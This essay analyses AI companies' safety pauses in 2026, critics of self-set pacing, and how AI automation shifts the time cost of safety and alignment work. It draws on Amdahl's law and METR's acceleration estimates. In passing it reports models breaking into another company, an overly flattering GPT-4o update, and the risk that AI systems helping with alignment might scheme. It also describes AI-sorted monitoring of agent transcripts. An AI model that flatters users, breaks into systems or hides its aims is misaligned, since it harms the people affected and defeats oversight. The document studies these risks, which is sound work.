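Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. The first Claude is probably the best example, because its release was delayed for a long time and a rival took the market in the meantime.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that sets it back in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its decision forced by circumstances that aren't obvious to outsiders. This last possibility matters for most of the pauses in 2026. After its models broke into another company, OpenAI risked a second, more serious break-in if it carried on as before. We can't infer much from a pause in those circumstances about how long a company would wait if nothing had gone wrong.

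Dave Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, doubts that companies should set their own pace at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions. His evidence is that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay taking the company public. He also argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way.

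One of those proposals is for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He expects that an evaluator who has a desk at Anthropic and earns a fifth as much as the staff around them will eventually apply for a job there. He thinks the arrangement would be closer to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

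Karpf wrote in September, before Anthropic postponed pretraining. The delay somewhat weakens his criticism, because no law or incident forced the company to accept it. But Anthropic was ahead at the time and its share price rose. His criticism is about what a company does when waiting would hurt its business, for example when a rival has just overtaken it, and none of Anthropic's delays in 2026 tested that.

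Other critics object to the length of the delays, including Häggström and the AI Futures Project's Lifland, who object to Anthropic's 14-day wait. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought companies still lacked serious preventative controls. That objection would apply even to a long pause, because a company that waits three months without fixing anything loses that time for very little safety.

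Amodei wants the government to be able to impose pauses. CyberScoop reports that he would rather block a model until its safeguards are good enough than limit the computing available for research, because blocking the model gives developers an incentive to make their technology safer. A company can end that kind of pause by meeting the standard, whereas a pause of fixed length ends on the same day even if the company does nothing useful in the meantime.

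### Delays that outsiders cannot check

Nearly everything public about these cases comes from the developers. Shepparton News reports that journalists asked OpenAI when the two-week slowdown had begun and that OpenAI didn't answer. Without a starting date, outsiders can't compare the slowdown with the original schedule or tell whether it overlapped with a gap OpenAI had already planned.

When OpenAI described its August pause, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web. Within two weeks, on 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its own riskier training for several weeks after the July incidents. That pause may well have been under way when it made the earlier statement. The two statements can be consistent, since a company can pause training in some environments without slowing down overall, but a reader in August would have concluded that only OpenAI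 had paused anything.

The six-week pretraining delay raises a similar doubt. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be moving on to post-training as already planned. In that case, the delay would slow its work little or not at all. Another commenter replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. Evaluators with access to internal schedules could settle the question more reliably. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would need to see plans made before the decision, since a schedule drawn up afterwards would show a delay either way.

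It is even harder to find out how often developers considered waiting and decided not to. Publicising a delay makes them look responsible, but they have little reason to announce that they rejected one. One exception is the overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI launched despite some testers' doubts. The public learned about those doubts only because the launch went wrong and OpenAI chose to explain why.

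## Does automation shrink the time cost or make it weigh more?

Automation can do both. AI systems can write tests, grade answers and run some alignment experiments, so safety work takes fewer days than it used to. But if they speed up the rest of development even more, safety work takes up a larger share of each development cycle, and a rival gains more by skipping it.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, describes how much a whole process gains when only part of it becomes faster. If p is the share of the original time that stays slow and the rest becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

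1 / (p + (1 − p)/k)

Suppose a developer needs 100 days for each model generation, and 20 of those days are safety work limited by how fast people can work. If AI makes the other work five times as fast, that work takes 16 days instead of 80. The whole cycle then takes 36 days, about 2.8 times as fast as before, and safety work's share of it rises from 20% to 56%. The cycle can't drop below 20 days, however fast the other work becomes.

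The safety work takes as long as before, but skipping it is more tempting. In the original cycle, a rival that did no safety work would finish a generation in 80 days and complete 1.25 generations for each one the careful developer completed. In the faster cycle, the rival would finish a generation in 16 days and complete 2.25.

The figures change if AI speeds up the safety work too:

| Speed of other work | Speed of safety work | Days of safety work | Full cycle | Safety's share | Rival's generations per careful generation |
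|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 20 | 100 days | 20% | 1.25 |
| 5 times | Unchanged | 20 | 36 days | 56% | 2.25 |
| 5 times | 2 times | 10 | 26 days | 38% | 1.63 |
| 5 times | 5 times | 4 | 20 days | 20% | 1.25 |
| 5 times | 10 times | 2 | 18 days | 11% | 1.13 |

In the third row, automation halves the days spent on safety work but nearly doubles their share of the cycle. The careful developer's disadvantage falls below its original level only if safety work speeds up more than everything else.

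The calculation assumes that nothing else can happen during the safety work, and that each generation needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. The second assumption can be wrong in either direction. Fast work can sometimes replace slow work. For example, a developer might run thousands of automated attacks on a model and ask its human testers to examine only the strangest results, which would shorten the 20 days.

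But faster development can also create more for people to check. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models work with AI as a series of small decisions, some of which are too new for the AI to handle. Instructing the AI, checking its output and correcting errors all take longer as the task grows. If the share of new decisions stays the same, a developer that attempts more also needs more human judgement. In the example, doubling the amount to check would increase the 20 days to 40 and lengthen the cycle to 56 days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports something similar at the company, where human code review became a bottleneck once AI had increased the amount of code.

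### How much faster has development become?

IT之家 reports that, by one of Anthropic's published measures, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

To get these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. One clear problem is that Claude is rating Claude. Another is that the index measures who leads a task, which doesn't necessarily show how much sooner the task is finished.

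Other figures measure speed more directly. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it ignores the quality of the code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that the Mythos Preview model let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised another staff survey, from Anthropic's February risk report, for problems including its sample size and framing.

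Even a true fourfold gain in researchers' output wouldn't make models improve four times as fast, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a July note, METR guesses that research and development as a whole would double in speed if researchers became about 3.5 times as productive.

By November, METR thought that Anthropic's progress probably had doubled, at least on well-specified tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks inside the company. Its main public measurement is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. As Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the index has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.)

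The result depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others, which would hide some of that progress.

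Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it removed information that could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

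If Anthropic's cycle matched the example and now took 50 days instead of 100, the same 20 days of safety work would take up 40% of it, and the other work would have become about 2.7 times as fast. This is only a rough translation, since a developer can also progress faster by making each generation a bigger improvement, without shortening the cycle.

### Is AI or computing responsible?

METR, which tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration, is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Tadepalli replies that this leaves out the computing researchers use for experiments. If AI lets them test K times as many ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them K times as much computing to do it with. In the formula Tadepalli uses, software progress would then speed up by

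K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

The first factor comes from labour and the second from computing, so AI's help accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI.

Tadepalli's argument depends on what Anthropic had reason to do, and the company's spending is at least consistent with that argument. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts its spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But much of that money may have gone to serving customers or to training.

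For a developer deciding whether to skip safety work, it hardly matters whether AI or extra computing made the other work faster. The source of the speedup matters more for alignment research that depends on thinking. Suppose software progress has become 2.5 times as fast. The formula implies that AI multiplied researchers' labour by about 5.3 if research computing stayed on its old trend, but by only 2.5 if computing grew in step with labour. The more of the acceleration we attribute to computing, the less reason we have to expect a similar acceleration in work that extra computing doesn't help.

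### Measured speed-ups of safety work

The best measurement comes from a study that Anthropic published in April 2026 on whether a weak model can train a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The study scores each method by how much of the strong model's ability it brings out:

gap recovered = (result − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score)

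The best possible score here is the one the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap to that score. Nine AI agents then worked on the problem for five days and closed 97%. According to Anthropic, the agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

We can't calculate a speed-up from this, because we don't know whether the two researchers would have reached 97%, or how long it would have taken them. The agents' best method also worked less well elsewhere. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, reports that it recovered 94% of the gap on a set of mathematics problems and 47% on coding, which was still twice the human result. The method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

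People also chose the problem and decided how to score it. Anthropic notes in its technical write-up that a computer can grade this task by its outcome, "unlike most of today's alignment research". The agents could try an idea, see the score and try another without waiting for anyone. Gains will probably be smaller on questions that have no such score.

AI can also shorten debugging, which took up part of OpenAI's nine months on InstructGPT. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days. This is a single case that the company chose to publish, but a team whose reinforcement learning run keeps failing could save days in the same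 way.

Automated code review has helped less. Anthropic now has a Claude model check proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws. When the company tested the model on old code, it found that the model would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, so it can't simply remove the human reviewers who have become its bottleneck.

The largest saving may be in monitoring AI agents. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for closer inspection, and that the roughly 50 with the highest priority go to people. If a person needed half an hour for each transcript (an invented figure), 50 would take 25 hours and all 100,000 would take 50,000 hours, a 40-hour week for 1,250 people. With AI sorting the transcripts, people's reading time needn't grow with the amount of agent work, but Anthropic has to rely on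 the sorting to put the serious cases among the 50.

AI feedback, which replaces many human labels, also saves time, as does automated testing before release. Few of these savings reduce the time people need to decide what a model should do or whether an unfamiliar result is worrying.

### An inefficient AI researcher may be good enough

Alignment may make an AI model less efficient at research. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argues that this matters less when the model does alignment research than when it serves customers. A product that costs 10% more to run than its competitors may lose many customers, but an aligned model doing alignment research doesn't have to compete for customers, and developers can share its findings.

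In Leike's example, the alignment work for a new AI system would cost 1% as much as developing the system. If the aligned model that does this work needs 1,000% more computing than an unaligned one, the cost rises to 11%, which a developer could still afford. But if each new generation had a much higher performance tax than the last, the taxes would compound and the work could become too expensive.

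He also considers a case where researchers need to find a lasting solution only once. Success then depends on whether humanity can raise enough money to find it in time. Unless the budget is very tight, a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax might be acceptable.

Time still matters in Leike's account because if alignment falls behind capabilities, developers have to slow down or pause AI progress, and he expected that to be very difficult to coordinate. So he recommends starting automated alignment research as early as possible and keeping its development and time-to-deployment taxes low.

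Whether money can solve the problem also depends on whether the extra attempts can run in parallel. If an aligned model needs 11 attempts where an unaligned model needs one, a developer with enough chips can run all 11 at once and lose no time. If each attempt has to build on the previous one, the performance tax becomes a delay, because the work takes 11 times as long.

### Research that takes years in sequence

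Nate Soares argued in 2022 that some alignment research has to happen in sequence, so adding researchers can't make up for a lack of time. In his toy example, 1,000 person-years of work remain. Researchers can divide 900 of them into five-year pieces and work on all the pieces at once, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years. Four people can work on these in parallel, but a thousand people would still need 25 years.

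If AGI is 26 years away, the researchers finish with a year to spare. If someone brings AGI forward by two years, the researchers run out of time, even if the same work completes all 900 person-years of the divisible research. Soares used this example to criticise people who advance AI capabilities on the grounds that their work helps alignment more. In his view, they use up scarce years to get more of the research that was easier to speed up anyway.

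Yudkowsky's 2017 essay was also about serial time, but it concerned the extra months within one project, while Soares was writing about a whole field. Many people can observe how existing models behave at the same time, but developing the right concepts for thinking about minds is harder to divide up. Soares compares the conceptual work to general relativity and to Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, each of which he thinks required years of someone's thought. Sometimes a field needs a new generation of researchers before it can abandon a misleading way of seeing a problem.

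The 25-year figure is an assumption, and Soares says his real picture is more complicated. He also gives no way to tell in advance how much alignment research is serial. The conceptual work may not be needed before AGI if developers can align each new model well enough by testing and correcting it. Otherwise, hiring more people at the last moment will help much less than they hope.

### Can AI speed up the thinking itself?

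Soares's argument counts against adding researchers, but AI might also make each researcher faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this serial labour acceleration. A fourfold acceleration is as useful as letting every employee do four hours of work without AI in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. When the essay appeared, its author thought Anthropic's models were very unlikely to be providing this much acceleration.

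After METR's November assessment, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arrived at a much higher figure. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The estimate has three steps:

- Capabilities also depend on training compute, so better methods would have to arrive about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
- If labour and computing for experiments matter about equally, labour has to grow by the square of that, or about four to nine times.
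- Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so after months of faster progress the gain may need to be about tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally report about a 12-fold gain. Cotra compares this to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Ten times as many employees wouldn't achieve the same, because a larger team doesn't get proportionally more done.

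If conceptual alignment research sped up tenfold, Soares's 25 years would shrink to two and a half. Alignment could gain on capabilities, because theory needs few experiments. On Cotra's numbers, capabilities would make only five years' worth of progress at the old rate in that time, while theorists would do 25 years' worth of thinking. Tadepalli's formula gives lower labour gains of 5.3 and 2.5, which would shorten the 25 years to about 4.7 and ten.

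But a tenfold gain in the value of all research labour doesn't make every kind of thinking ten times as fast. Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate, which covers well-specified tasks. This conversion is uncertain, since the METR note's guess for the same doubling is 3.5 times. If AI makes coding 50 times as fast but barely helps anyone find a better concept, the serial part of alignment may still take decades.

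Anthropic has some evidence on models' research judgement from 129 moments in real work when a researcher had followed an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A Claude judge, given the session's outcome, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The best model from five months earlier scored 51%. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

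AI models are therefore getting better at noticing a wrong turn, but at the time of the test they seldom improved on good human decisions. Choosing the next step in an investigation is also much easier than rebuilding a field's concepts. Because new generations of models arrive every few months, they might help a field drop a bad framing sooner than new human researchers would. But developers train models on what the field has already written, so the models may pick up the same framing.

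### Who checks the work?

Faster research shortens the delay only if someone can tell which results to trust. Suppose AI agents produce 100 alignment results a month and people can properly check ten. If the agents become ten times faster, they will produce 1,000 results a month, but people will still be able to check only ten.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it, including the AI. Most real evaluation mixes the two. People have to spend time checking each new piece, but they can do much of the checking of the AI in advance and could then accept more of its work without reading it closely. They would first need good reason to trust the AI, though, and that may depend on the alignment research they want it to do.

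Carlsmith finds some comfort in the fact that developers automating capabilities research, or science more generally, also have to tell good results from bad ones. That should slow them down too, and it gives many people a commercial reason to look for solutions. Still, a mistake in alignment research could do more harm, and the solutions might arrive too late in an intelligence explosion. By then, developers would have lost much of the time they needed for alignment, and the AI systems helping them might be more likely to scheme (hide their real aims while pursuing them).

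A commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubts that alignment research is as easy to automate as capabilities research. Capabilities research ultimately has objective measures of success, such as revenue, but people have to judge whether alignment has succeeded, and they may be wrong. Developers can also try again after failing to build a more capable model, but they may not be able to after failing to align a very powerful one. If the commenter is right, AI will speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, as in the second and third rows of the table for the 100-day cycle. Careful developers will then fall further behind with each generation unless their rivals have to do the same checks.
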